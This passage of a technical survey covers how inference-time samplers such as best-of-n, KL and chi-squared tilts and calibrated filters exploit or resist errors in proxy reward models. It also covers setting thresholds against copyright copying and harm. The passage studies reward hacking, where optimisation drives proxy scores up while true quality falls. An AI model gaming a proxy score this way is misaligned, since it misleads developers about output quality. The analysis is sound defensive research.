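The proxy score is true quality plus an error. Kwa and colleagues prove that the protection a KL limit gives depends on how common very large errors are. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t above zero. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed under the base model, then for any target average score and any KL limit, however small, some sampler reaches the target while staying below the limit.

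Suppose that the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of 1 or more, and is independent of true quality. A sampler makes responses with errors above some large t more common and keeps the relative probabilities of all other responses the same. Errors above t average 1.5 × t, which gives these results:

| Errors made more common | Probability under the base model | Probability under the sampler | Gain in mean proxy score | KL (nats) |
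|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 1% | 150 | 0.22 |
| above 1 million | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.1% | 1,500 | 0.034 |
| above 100 million | 10⁻²⁴ | 0.01% | 15,000 | 0.0045 |

From each row to the next, the gain grows tenfold and the divergence falls to less than a sixth. Average true quality does not change, because the sampler selects responses only for their errors. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

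The theorem shows that such samplers exist, but an optimiser may find a different one. Kwa and colleagues still think that a KL threshold would probably leave true quality near the base model's level, because making a rare exploit more extreme can raise the proxy score without increasing divergence, whereas improving ordinary responses increases it. Selecting only responses above a score cut-off has the same weakness. If the errors have a sufficiently heavier tail than true quality, average quality returns to the base model's level as the cut-off rises. A proxy score with a fixed maximum rules out the unlimited gains, but not the rise and fall in the first table.

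### When a KL limit does help

If the proxy score is light-tailed, a small divergence allows only a small gain. With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, a gain of 150 would require 11,250 nats under the square-root law, compared with 0.22 nats in the heavy-tailed case.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the optimal sampler's true quality without bound if the error and true quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit. For example, suppose both follow normal distributions with standard deviation 1. At a divergence of 4 nats, the optimal tilt raises the proxy score by 4, of which 2 is true quality and 2 is error. True quality keeps rising at higher divergences, so independent noise of this kind cannot explain the fall that Gao and colleagues observed.

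To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat roughly followed a bell curve, as did a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model's scores for random tokens. The shape of Starling's score distribution for random tokens was ambiguous. Random samples can miss very rare exploits, so the researchers also searched for high-scoring token sequences. The best one they found had a surprisal of about 1,340 nats. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the mean score by only 0.026.

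These results suggest that the two models' errors are light-tailed, but do not measure the errors directly. Independence is also doubtful, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledge. No score in this section's first table exceeds 1, so the tails are as light as possible, but quality still collapses because the errors are concentrated among the highest scores.

### Coverage and the trouble with large n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, ask how good any method can be when its score is wrong. They measure regret, the shortfall in average true quality compared with some better sampler. The limit depends on the proxy's mean squared error over the base model's responses and on coverage. Coverage is the better sampler's probability for a response divided by the base model's, averaged over the better sampler's responses. If 5% of the base model's responses are correct,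 and the better sampler returns only those responses with their relative probabilities unchanged, the coverage is 20. Lower coverage means the base model already produces good answers more often.

For any method, and any coverage of at least 16 that the base model allows, Huang and colleagues prove that there is a case with a regret of at least

¼ × √( coverage × mean squared error )

With a coverage of 20 and a mean squared error of 0.01, this is 0.11. More computation cannot remove it, because the average error can be small even when the error on correct answers is large. For example, an error of 0.45 on the 5% of answers that are correct, and none elsewhere, gives a mean squared error of 0.01.

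Best-of-n can do much worse than this limit. Suppose the same mean squared error of 0.01 comes entirely from 1% of responses, which are worthless but receive a perfect score of 1. The chance of drawing at least one of them is 10% with 10 draws, 63% with 100 and 99% with 500. More draws raise the chance of including a good response, but also of including one whose score is far too high.

The best choice of n balances these effects, but it does not always bring the regret down to the lower bound. In the worst cases, the regret shrinks in proportion to e^(2/3), where e is the square root of the mean squared error, while the lower bound shrinks in proportion to e. Cutting the regret to a tenth can therefore require an error 32 times smaller instead of ten times smaller. With a well-chosen n, best-of-n comes close to the lower bound when the better sampler's largest probability ratio is no higher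 than its average ratio, as is true of the sampler that returns only correct answers.

### Penalising the ratio instead of its logarithm

Huang and colleagues replace KL with the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(q||p) = ½ × Σ p(y) × ( q(y)/p(y) − 1 )²

This equals half the average ratio of q to p over q's outputs, minus one-half. KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, which grows far more slowly. In the earlier example, where a sentence's probability rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, the KL divergence is 0.08 nats and the chi-squared divergence is 50. For mild changes, the two measures are nearly equal. Both are about 0.05 when a 50–50 choice becomes 66–34.

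A chi-squared limit also controls the proxy's errors directly. The average size of the error under q is at most

√( (1 + 2χ²) × mean squared error under p )

With a mean squared error of 0.01 and a chi-squared divergence of at most 1, the average error is at most 0.17. This holds even for heavy-tailed errors, if their mean squared error is finite. In the heavy-tailed table, the KL divergence shrinks from row to row, but the chi-squared divergence starts at 50 million and grows 10,000-fold with each row.

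Under a chi-squared penalty of strength β, the best sampler is

q(y) = p(y) × max( 0, (score − c)/β )

where c is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight rises in a straight line with the score, whereas under a KL penalty it rises exponentially. Suppose 99% of responses score 0.5, 1% score 1, and β is 0.1. A KL penalty raises the share of top scorers from 1% to 60%, while a chi-squared penalty raises it to 6%. If the top scores are errors, the chi-squared sampler loses far less. If they are correct, it gains far less.

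The method, called InferenceTimePessimism, draws a set of responses from the base model and uses their scores to estimate c. It then considers draws one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first it accepts. With scores between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no response becomes more than 11 times as probable, so a few dozen draws are usually enough. Under a KL penalty of the same strength, a response can become nearly e¹⁰ (about 22,000) times as probable, and rejection sampling could need that many draws.

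Extra draws bring the output closer to the chosen distribution without making the optimisation stronger, so the guarantee for a given β does not weaken as the number of draws grows. With the best β, the guarantee matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The best β depends on the coverage and the proxy's error, and developers seldom know either.

On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-8,192. The base model was Phi-3-Mini, and the table gives the percentage improvement in its accuracy:

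| Reward model | Parameters | Chi-squared method | Best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +12.4% | +13.1% |

The margins of error are about one percentage point, so only the difference for OASST is clear. With that reward model, best-of-n accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. The researchers reported the chi-squared method at its best β but fixed best-of-n at 8,192 draws. The comparison therefore shows that the chi-squared method is robust to a poor reward model, but not that it beats best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

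### Finding the best strength from labelled data

A developer who can measure true quality on a sample of responses can look for the peak directly. HedgeTune, from *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, ranks responses that have both proxy and true scores by their proxy score, then calculates how average true quality would change with n. In the example that opened this section, estimated quality peaks at n = 2.62, which HedgeTune rounds to 3. For smoothed best-of-n, it looks for the strength at which proxy rank and true quality have zero covariance among the returned responses. While the covariance is positive, favouring higher ranks still improves quality.

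In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, the proxy was wrong only for the top-scoring 5%. With about 50 or more draws, smoothed best-of-n at the strength HedgeTune chose had about 10% higher true reward than ordinary best-of-n. For proxies trained on noisy comparisons, an ordinary search over settings located the peak. When a proxy was wrong throughout, the best strength was zero, which returns the base model's distribution.

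The theorem the paper uses to support this search is false as stated. It claims that average true quality has at most one turning point as n grows, for any bounded measure of quality. In one counterexample, true quality is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles by proxy score and for the top 0.1%, and 0 for the rest. Average quality is then 0.40 with one draw, 0.61 with three, 0.05 with 50 and almost 1 with 10,000. Average quality has at most one peak if true quality rises and then falls with proxy rank, as in the opening example. Otherwise, a developer should estimate average quality over the whole range of n instead of stopping at the first turning point.

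HedgeTune needs true scores only once, and they can come from a stronger model that is too expensive for everyday use. But it chooses the strength for the calibration prompts as a group, and the true score for an individual prompt may peak at a different strength.

### Adapting to each prompt's scores

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, set the strength separately for each prompt, using only its proxy scores. Their method gives each draw a weight of

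( 1 + (α − 1) × score/λ )^( 1/(α − 1) )

and picks one at random in proportion to these weights. As α approaches 1, the weights become the exponential ones of a KL penalty. At α = 2 they rise in a straight line, as they do under a chi-squared penalty. With λ = 0.1, a response scoring 1 is 148 times as likely to be picked as one scoring 0.5 when α is close to 1, 2.9 times as likely at α = 1.5 and 1.8 times as likely at α = 2.

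To choose α, the software measures how far the top scores fall short of the maximum of 1. It divides the shortfall of the best response outside the top group by the shortfall of each response inside it, then averages the logarithms of these ratios. If two top responses fall short by 0.01 and 0.05 and the next best response by 0.1, the average is 1.5. If the shortfalls are 0.08, 0.09 and 0.1, the average is 0.16. A higher average means more responses lie very close to the maximum, and it moves α towards 2. Hsu and colleagues call this a heavy tail, but the heavy tails in Kwa and colleagues' theorem involve scores with no practical maximum.

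Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails with up to 1,024 draws on GSM8K, two other sets of questions with checkable answers, and a set of general instructions. Best-of-n's true reward often fell at large n, and the chi-squared method stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally reached a higher peak than the chi-squared method, without the later fall seen in best-of-n.

The method doesn't need true scores while running, but developers have to check its settings on validation data. The estimate is also noisy with fewer than 50 draws. A more basic weakness is that the proxy's accuracy cannot be judged from its scores alone. An accurate scorer that rates many excellent responses highly produces the same pattern near the maximum as a flawed scorer that overrates many poor ones, so the method becomes equally conservative in both cases.

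### Holding back unlikely tokens

*Guiding LLMs at Inference Time via Bregman Tilting* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2026) studies models that attempt a problem, receive written feedback and try again. At each token, the paper's method runs the model on two prompts. Both include the previous attempt, but only one includes the feedback. A token's score is its log-probability with the feedback minus its log-probability without it. The method then takes the next-token distribution with the feedback and tilts it towards tokens with higher scores.

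A setting α between 0 and 1, unrelated to the α in Best-of-Tails, determines how the method measures distance from that starting distribution. At α = 1 the measure is KL, and the result is the usual exponential tilt. At α = 0 the penalty is

Σ ( q(y)/p(y) − ln( q(y)/p(y) ) − 1 )

Each token counts equally in this sum, however small its probability under p, so multiplying a rare token's probability adds as much to the sum as multiplying a common token's by the same factor. For very unlikely tokens, the change in log-probability is roughly the change under the exponential tilt multiplied by p(y)^(1−α), which at α = 0 is the token's own probability.

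The experiments used a step size of 1 for the KL setting and 48 for α = 0. Suppose a token has a probability of one in 1,000 and a score 5 above the average. The KL setting could make it up to 148 times as likely, while α = 0 could make it at most 1.3 times as likely, despite the larger step. The smaller increase under α = 0 helps when the scores are unreliable for tokens the model considers unlikely. Block and colleagues prove that a small enough step raises the chance of a correct answer if the scores and the tokens' chances of leading to one have a positive covariance. The covariance gives extra weight to likely tokens, and a lower α increases that weight.

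They tested the method with Qwen3-4B on two sets of programming problems and two mathematics competitions. It worked alongside two ways of prompting: Self-Refine, in which the model revises its own last attempt, and RSA, in which it sees four earlier attempts. The table shows the percentage of correct attempts in the fifth round:

| Problems | Prompting method | Prompting alone | With KL tilt | With α = 0 |
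|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Self-Refine | 38.6 | 39.9 | 41.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | RSA | 43.6 | 45.9 | 47.0 |
| MBPP+ (hard) | Self-Refine | 64.3 | 67.1 | 67.8 |
| MBPP+ (hard) | RSA | 72.9 | 77.5 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Self-Refine | 70.3 | 71.8 | 73.2 |
| AIME 2025 | RSA | 80.7 | 84.5 | 85.9 |
| HMMT February 2025 | Self-Refine | 55.3 | 57.8 | 58.2 |
| HMMT February 2025 | RSA | 68.7 | 74.5 | 74.6 |

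The setting α = 0 had the highest average in every row. It also had the highest share of problems solved by at least one of 16 attempts, with one tie. But most of the improvement over prompting came from the feedback score, which the KL tilt also uses. Replacing KL added between 0.1 and 1.4 percentage points. The standard errors were 0.2 to 1.4 points, so some of these differences could be chance. Block and colleagues tested no values of α between 0 and 1.

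The difference was larger in how often the model repeated an answer after the feedback had identified it as wrong. On AIME with Self-Refine, the model did this 44% of the time with prompting alone, 30% with the KL tilt and 22% with α = 0.

Unlike HedgeTune, this method doesn't need a set of true scores, but it needs informative feedback on each attempt. For programming, the feedback came from running the code on tests, including half of the benchmark's normally hidden tests. For mathematics, it came from a 27-billion-parameter model that reviewed each attempt without seeing the correct answer. Running the second prompt made generation 1.1 to 1.3 times slower.

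## Choosing and checking a threshold

Most developers choose a threshold by running the sampler at a range of settings, plotting harm against quality, and picking a point on the curve. HedgeTune automates this kind of search for developers who have true scores.

### Sweeping the settings

He and colleagues tried eleven allowances for anchored decoding and reported the best quality among those that met the 75% mark for copying reduction. They chose 75% because practical systems need a substantial reduction in copying, but they acknowledge that the right level of protection depends on the task.

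The 75% mark is most useful for comparing methods at a similar level of protection. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words from the smaller model. With TinyComma and Llama 3.1, it reached a factuality of 0.44 and a fluency of 3.77, while anchored decoding reached 0.53 and 4.02. Instructing the base model not to output copyrighted text never met the 75% mark.

The amount of copying the mark allows depends on how much the base model copies. In the earlier example, a method had to cut the longest copied run from 20 words to 8. If the base model's longest run averaged 100 words instead, cutting it to 28 would be enough.

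An allowance that works in one test may fail in another. Doubling the length of the response doubles the total budget. In Vijayavallabh's tests, copying began when the allowance was close to the protected text's surprisal per token. That surprisal varies between safe models and between books. A long opening from a book can also lead the model to reproduce text that it would not reproduce from a short one.

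Temperature also affects how much copying a threshold allows. In the earlier novel example, the safe model gives the memorised word a probability of 1% and the base model gives it 98%. Lowering the temperature of both models from 1 to 0.7 reduces the safe model's probability to 0.14%, so an allowance of 0.5 nats lets the word appear 14% of the time instead of 22%. If the safe model already gives a protected word a high probability, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect, and copying the word uses less of the allowance.

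Picking a setting from test results also introduces a bias. If all eleven settings cause harm in 3% of responses and a developer tests each on 100 separate responses, there is a 41% chance that at least one setting shows no harm. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang et al., 2026) points out that choosing the most aggressive setting that looks safe favours settings whose harm the test happened to understate. Testing the chosen setting again on fresh prompts removes this bias.

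### Starting from the harm to be excluded

A developer can instead choose a threshold by working backwards from a particular harm. For copying, Vijayavallabh recommends publishing the ratio of the allowance per token to the protected text's surprisal per token under the safe model. An allowance of 0.5 nats per token gives a ratio of 0.16 if the surprisal is 3.2 nats per token, but 0.25 if it is 2.

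The budget equals the text's surprisal, and the guarantee becomes vacuous, when this ratio equals the text's length divided by the maximum response length. For a 50-token passage, this happens at a ratio of one quarter if responses can have 200 tokens, and at one fortieth if they can have 2,000.

The allowance must be well below that point to give a useful guarantee. Suppose a developer wants a response of up to 500 tokens to have at most a one in 1,000 chance of copying a certain 20-token text. Vijayavallabh measured a median surprisal of 159.8 nats for 50 tokens. Scaling that down to 20 tokens gives the text a surprisal of about 63.9 nats.

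With max-divergence, the text's probability can be at most eᴷ × e^(−63.9). Setting this to one in 1,000 gives K = 63.9 − 6.9, or 57.0 nats. Dividing by 500 tokens gives an allowance of 0.114 nats per token, a ratio of about 0.036. With KL, the event inequality gives

K = 0.001 × (63.9 − 6.9) + 0.999 × ln 0.999 = 0.056 nats

or about 0.0001 nats per token.

These limits tighten further as the number of queries grows. If a user can make 100 queries and the total probability of a complete copy must be at most one in 1,000, each response can have a probability of at most one in 100,000. If the user can also piece the text together from several responses, the budgets add up, so all 100 responses must share a single budget. The last row below assumes that the safe model is as unlikely to produce the pieces as the whole text.

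| Event to keep below one in 1,000 | Max-divergence allowance per token | KL allowance per token |
|---|---|---|
| A copy in one response | 0.114 | 0.0001 |
| A complete copy in any of 100 responses | 0.105 | 0.000001 |
| A copy pieced together from 100 responses | 0.0011 | 0.000001 |

Even these figures are somewhat too high. They apply to an exact copy at the start of a response, but a 20-token text could begin at any of 481 positions. If it were equally unlikely at each, the surprisal of it appearing anywhere could be lower by up to ln 481, or 6.2 nats. A reduction of 6.2 nats would lower the first max-divergence allowance to 0.102. The 63.9 nats is also only a typical value. Some 20-token texts have a lower surprisal, so a developer who wants to protect a whole collection should use the lowest surprisal in it.

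The max-divergence version of anchored decoding barely improved on the safe model at about 0.42 nats per token, so a limit of 0.114 nats per token would probably help even less. Best-of-64 sampling from the safe model uses 4.16 nats per response, which is within the limits in the first two rows. In the third, it could answer only 13 queries before exceeding 57 nats.

Vijayavallabh also tested a method whose limit does not grow with the length of the response. It caps the max-divergence at each token so that the total over any span of up to 50 tokens stays below a fixed number of nats, whatever text came before. With a limit of 125 nats per span and the stronger model in its chat template, its responses scored 0.160 higher than those from best-of-64. In theory, this limit keeps the probability of exactly copying the median 50-token passage below one in a trillion. However, at about the same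 limit, a memorising model in the same setup began to produce near-copies, which the guarantee constrains less tightly.

### How much divergence a tilt can cause

A developer who tilts the base model's probabilities can choose the strength η directly instead of searching for it at every token. The range of the scores then bounds the KL divergence.

The divergence rises at a rate of η times the variance of the scores under the tilted distribution. If the scores span a range of R, their variance is at most R²/4, which they reach when half the probability lies at each end of the range. The rate is therefore at most η × R²/4. Adding up this rate as the strength rises from zero to η gives

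KL(q||p) ≤ η² × R² / 8

In the three-token example, the strength is 1.29 and the scores run from 0.2 to 0.9, a range of 0.7. The actual divergence, 0.100 nats, is close to the ceiling of 0.102 because the probability stays split fairly evenly between the low-scoring token and the two high-scoring ones.

Solving the formula for strength gives √(8K)/R, which keeps the divergence at or below K whatever probabilities the model assigns. For a threshold of 0.1 nats in the same example, this gives a strength of 1.28, almost the same as the search found. To keep a 200-token response within 10 nats when scores run from 0 to 1, the developer would allow 0.05 nats per token and use a strength of 0.63. This will often be lower than necessary, because scores usually differ little between possible next tokens. Where they span only 0.1, a strength of 0.63 keeps the divergence at or below 0.0005 nats.

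Other published limits grow in proportion to the strength rather than its square. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on the order of the strength times the range. It treats the range as a setting and caps the scores to keep the sampler from moving too far. In its example, a base model gives a politically left-leaning answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time, and the user prefers the neutral one. At a strength of 1, scoring these answers 1 and 2 respectively raises the neutral answer's share to 23%. Scores of 0 and 3 raise it to 69%.

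| Example | Strength | Range | Actual KL (nats) | η²R²/8 | ηR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three tokens | 1.29 | 0.7 | 0.100 | 0.102 | 0.90 |
| Political answers, scores 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Political answers, scores 0 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 1.13 | 3 |

Wang and colleagues prove that the best scores within a cap take only two values, the maximum for responses above a certain quality and zero for the rest. Scores at the two ends of a range can have the largest variance the range allows, so a sampler using them can come close to the squared ceiling.

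The squared ceiling is the lower of the two when η × R is below 8. At η × R = 12, for example, it is 18 nats and the other ceiling is 12 nats. A developer can calculate both and use the smaller.

The squared ceiling also applies to smoothed best-of-n. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (Phan, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) proves that this sampler's divergence never exceeds that of the tilt it approximates. With 64 draws, a strength of 2 and scores between 0 and 1, its divergence is therefore at most 0.5 nats. The formula by Aminian and colleagues gives a ceiling of 1.90 nats for the same case and approaches η × R as the number of draws grows.

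### Calibrating a cut-off on held-out responses

Value-filtered decoding bans tokens whose estimated chance of leading to a safe response is below a cut-off, which developers can calibrate. Einbinder and colleagues first choose α, the share of safe responses they are willing to disturb, then use held-out data to find the matching cut-off.

They collect responses that the base model wrote and a judge marked as safe. For each one, they record the lowest estimated value at any token. The filter would have disturbed a response only if the cut-off were above its lowest value, so one pass through the data shows how many responses any cut-off would disturb. With n safe responses, the rule allows the cut-off to disturb at most

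(n + 1) × α, rounded down, minus 1

of them, and selects the highest cut-off that meets this condition.

One set of prompts had 1,000 held-out examples, of which about 860 were safe. With α = 5%, the rule permits 42 disturbed responses, so the cut-off is the 43rd-lowest recorded value. The next safe response is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that its lowest value is below the cut-off is at most 43 in 861, just under 5%. With fewer than 19 safe responses, the rule gives no cut-off at α = 5%.

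The guarantee holds no matter how poor the value estimates are. But poor estimates give some safe responses very low values, which forces the cut-off down and makes the filter less effective against harmful responses. In the experiments, the rate of needless interventions closely followed the chosen α.

The main assumption is that the calibration responses and future safe responses are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. New kinds of prompts, an updated base model or a different temperature would violate this assumption. The guarantee also depends on the judge's safety labels. If the judge wrongly marks some harmful responses as safe, the rule lowers the cut-off to leave them undisturbed.

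Calibration controls only the disturbance of safe responses. It doesn't limit how many harmful responses get through, so the developer has to measure that separately.

### Calibrating the departure from a safe model

Prinster and colleagues calibrate a limit on harm itself. They begin with a safe policy whose average harm is already acceptable, and an optimised policy whose harm is unknown. A policy here is any rule that assigns probabilities to actions, such as a language model assigning probabilities to responses. They cap the optimised policy's probability for each action at b times the safe policy's and rescale:

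q(y) = min( r(y), b × p(y) ) / Z

where p is the safe policy and r the optimised one. A very small b gives the safe policy, and a very large one gives the optimised policy.

Because of the rescaling, q can give an action much more than b times its probability under the safe policy. In the novel example, b = 2 cuts the memorised word's probability from 98% to 2% before rescaling. The alternative also has a probability of 2% under the base model, so rescaling raises both to 50%. The memorised word then appears 50 times as often as under the safe model. With b = 0.1, the memorised word appears 4.8% of the time. The choice of b must therefore depend on how much harm the rescaled distribution causes.

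The method uses the safe policy's past actions to estimate this harm. It weights each action by its probability under q divided by its probability when it was taken, so actions that q makes more likely count for more. It then adds one imaginary action with the greatest possible harm and weight.

Suppose that two of 99 past responses were harmful and the limit is 5%. If a candidate q makes the harmful responses 1.5 times as likely, and no other response increases by a larger factor, the estimate is (2 × 1.5 + 1.5)/(99 + 1.5), or 4.5%, and the method accepts q. If the largest factor is instead 2, and it again applies to the harmful responses, the estimate is (4 + 2)/(99 + 2), or 5.9%, and the method rejects q.

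Average harm need not rise steadily with b, so the method starts from the safe end, raises b in steps, and stops at the first value whose estimate exceeds the limit. For harm scores between 0 and 1 and a limit α below one half, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is at most

α + (1 − α) × ε

where ε measures how much the chosen b changes, in relative terms, when one calibration example is swapped for another. With α = 5% and ε = 0.02, the bound is 6.9%. The proof assumes exact weights, but these take too long to compute, so the software approximates them. It estimates the largest weight from a sample, which may not include the action with the highest ratio.

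Prinster and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 14 million parameters, which proposed sequences for an artificial problem resembling protein design. Without the limit, more than 80% of its proposals eventually broke the design rules. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The researchers also reduced false claims in answers to medical questions, but with a related method that removes claims from finished answers. Neither experiment tested whether the cap on probabilities can prevent harmful responses from a chatbot.

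### Estimating the divergence

Because software can compute each token's KL divergence exactly, it is easy to check whether a method such as anchored decoding stays within its budget. Vijayavallabh added up the per-token divergences in each of more than 100,000 responses and found that none exceeded its budget.

If a sampler has no such limit, the developer has to use samples to estimate the divergence of whole responses, and the samples may not include rare responses with very large log-ratios. Suppose a sampler matches the safe model except that it recites a passage with a surprisal of 159.8 nats in 1% of its responses. Its KL divergence from the safe model is 1.54 nats. In a test of 100 responses, there is a 37% chance that none contains the passage, in which case the estimate, which is the average log-ratio, is about −0.01 nats.

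Adding up exact token divergences would not help much here, because most of the divergence occurs partway through the passage, at tokens that only the reciting responses reach.

For a tilt of whole responses, developers often know the scores but not the number Z that makes the probabilities sum to one. Phan and colleagues study an estimate that does not need it. The developer draws N responses from the reference model, weights each by e^(η × score), and divides the weights by their total to get shares w₁ to w_N. The estimate is

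Σ wᵢ × ln( N × wᵢ )

This is zero when all the responses have equal weight and close to its maximum, ln N, when one response has nearly all the weight.

Phan and colleagues prove that the average of this estimate exceeds the tilt's true divergence by at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, for any N. They assume nothing about the largest weight. A computer search suggests the largest possible excess is closer to 0.15 nats.

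However, the estimate can fall far below the true value. With 1,000 draws, it cannot exceed 6.9 nats, even if the true divergence is 20. Earlier work shows that reliable estimates generally need about e^KL draws, which is about 22,000 for a divergence of 10 nats and 10⁴³ for 100.

The estimate can also miss a smaller divergence. Suppose a tilt raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one half, and all the other responses have equal scores. The true divergence is 6.2 nats, but 1,000 draws from the original distribution have a 99.9% chance of missing that response. In that case, the estimate is zero.

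A smoothed best-of-1,000 sampler is much less affected, because it can return the rare response only if it draws it. It would return that response only about once in 1,000 times, and its divergence would be about 0.006 nats. Phan and colleagues prove that the estimate's average is never below the sampler's divergence if both use the same number of draws. In their experiments, averaging the estimate over 16 sets of draws was enough for a reliable upper limit. The same estimate would greatly understate the divergence of the exact tilt.

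### Auditing the safe model by sampling

The event limits used for copying depend on the event's probability under the safe model. Software can compute this probability for one exact text, but not for the set of all its near-copies. Vijayavallabh proposes estimating the probability for the set by drawing N responses from the safe model and checking whether each contains a near-copy.

If no near-copy appears in N draws, the probability of drawing one is below 3/N with 95% confidence, because an event with probability 3/N would fail to appear in N draws only about e⁻³, or 5%, of the time. Best-of-n makes any event at most n times as likely, so its probability of returning a near-copy is at most 3n/N, with the same confidence.

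To show that this probability is below 1%, the developer needs 300 × n draws without a near-copy, which is 2,400 for best-of-8 and 19,200 for best-of-64. The result applies to one prompt at one temperature. To cover 100 prompts with the same overall confidence, the chance of error on each must be 0.05%, which raises the 3 in the formula to 7.6. Best-of-64 would then need about 48,600 draws per prompt.

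Vijayavallabh recommends testing every prompt length that the service accepts, because a longer opening from a book does not always make a model more likely to continue it.

Sampling cannot practically check a budget of 100 nats. A max-divergence of 100 nats allows an event to become e¹⁰⁰ times as likely, so the audit needs more than 3 × e¹⁰⁰ draws, or about 8 × 10⁴³, before it can rule anything out. A KL budget of 100 nats also rules out nothing unless the event's surprisal is above 100 nats, so checking it takes at least as many draws. Holding the event to 1% under this KL budget would require a surprisal of about 10,000 nats. The method that sets a fixed limit on every 50-token span has the same problem, since checking even a 40-nat limit would take about 7 × 10¹⁷ draws.

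A developer could test the modified sampler directly instead of auditing the safe model. If about 300 responses to a prompt include no near-copy, this shows that the probability of one is below 1% for that prompt, whatever the budget. But the result applies only to the sampler that was tested. An audit of the safe model remains valid for best-of-n even if the developer later changes the scorer or an attacker designs it.

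### Every prompt or the average prompt

Some of these limits hold for each prompt separately, while others hold only on average.

| Method | What it limits | Where the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Anchored decoding | KL divergence from the safe model | Every prompt |
| Best-of-n | Max-divergence from the sampled model | Every prompt |
| Tilt of fixed strength | KL divergence from the base model | Every prompt, if scores stay within the range |
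| Calibrated value filter | Share of safe responses disturbed | Average over safe responses |
| Calibrated price of harm | Average harmfulness score | Average over prompts |
| Conformal policy control | Average harm | Average over prompts and calibration sets |

The first three hold for prompts that nobody has tested, but a limit on divergence limits harm only if the reference model rarely produces that harm. The calibrated limits apply to harm directly, but they depend on the mix of prompts staying the same. Chittepu and colleagues, whose method calibrates the penalty for harm, acknowledge that a mismatch between calibration prompts and real ones may affect it. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring the prompts and recalibrating when they change.

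An average failure rate is an especially poor guide to risk when users choose their prompts to cause harm. If a sampler always fails on one calibration prompt in 1,000 and never on the others, its average failure rate is 0.1%, but a user who finds that prompt can get the harmful response every time. Calibrating separately for different kinds of prompt would reveal some of these differences in failure rate, but the developer has to think of the kinds in advance and collect enough examples of each.
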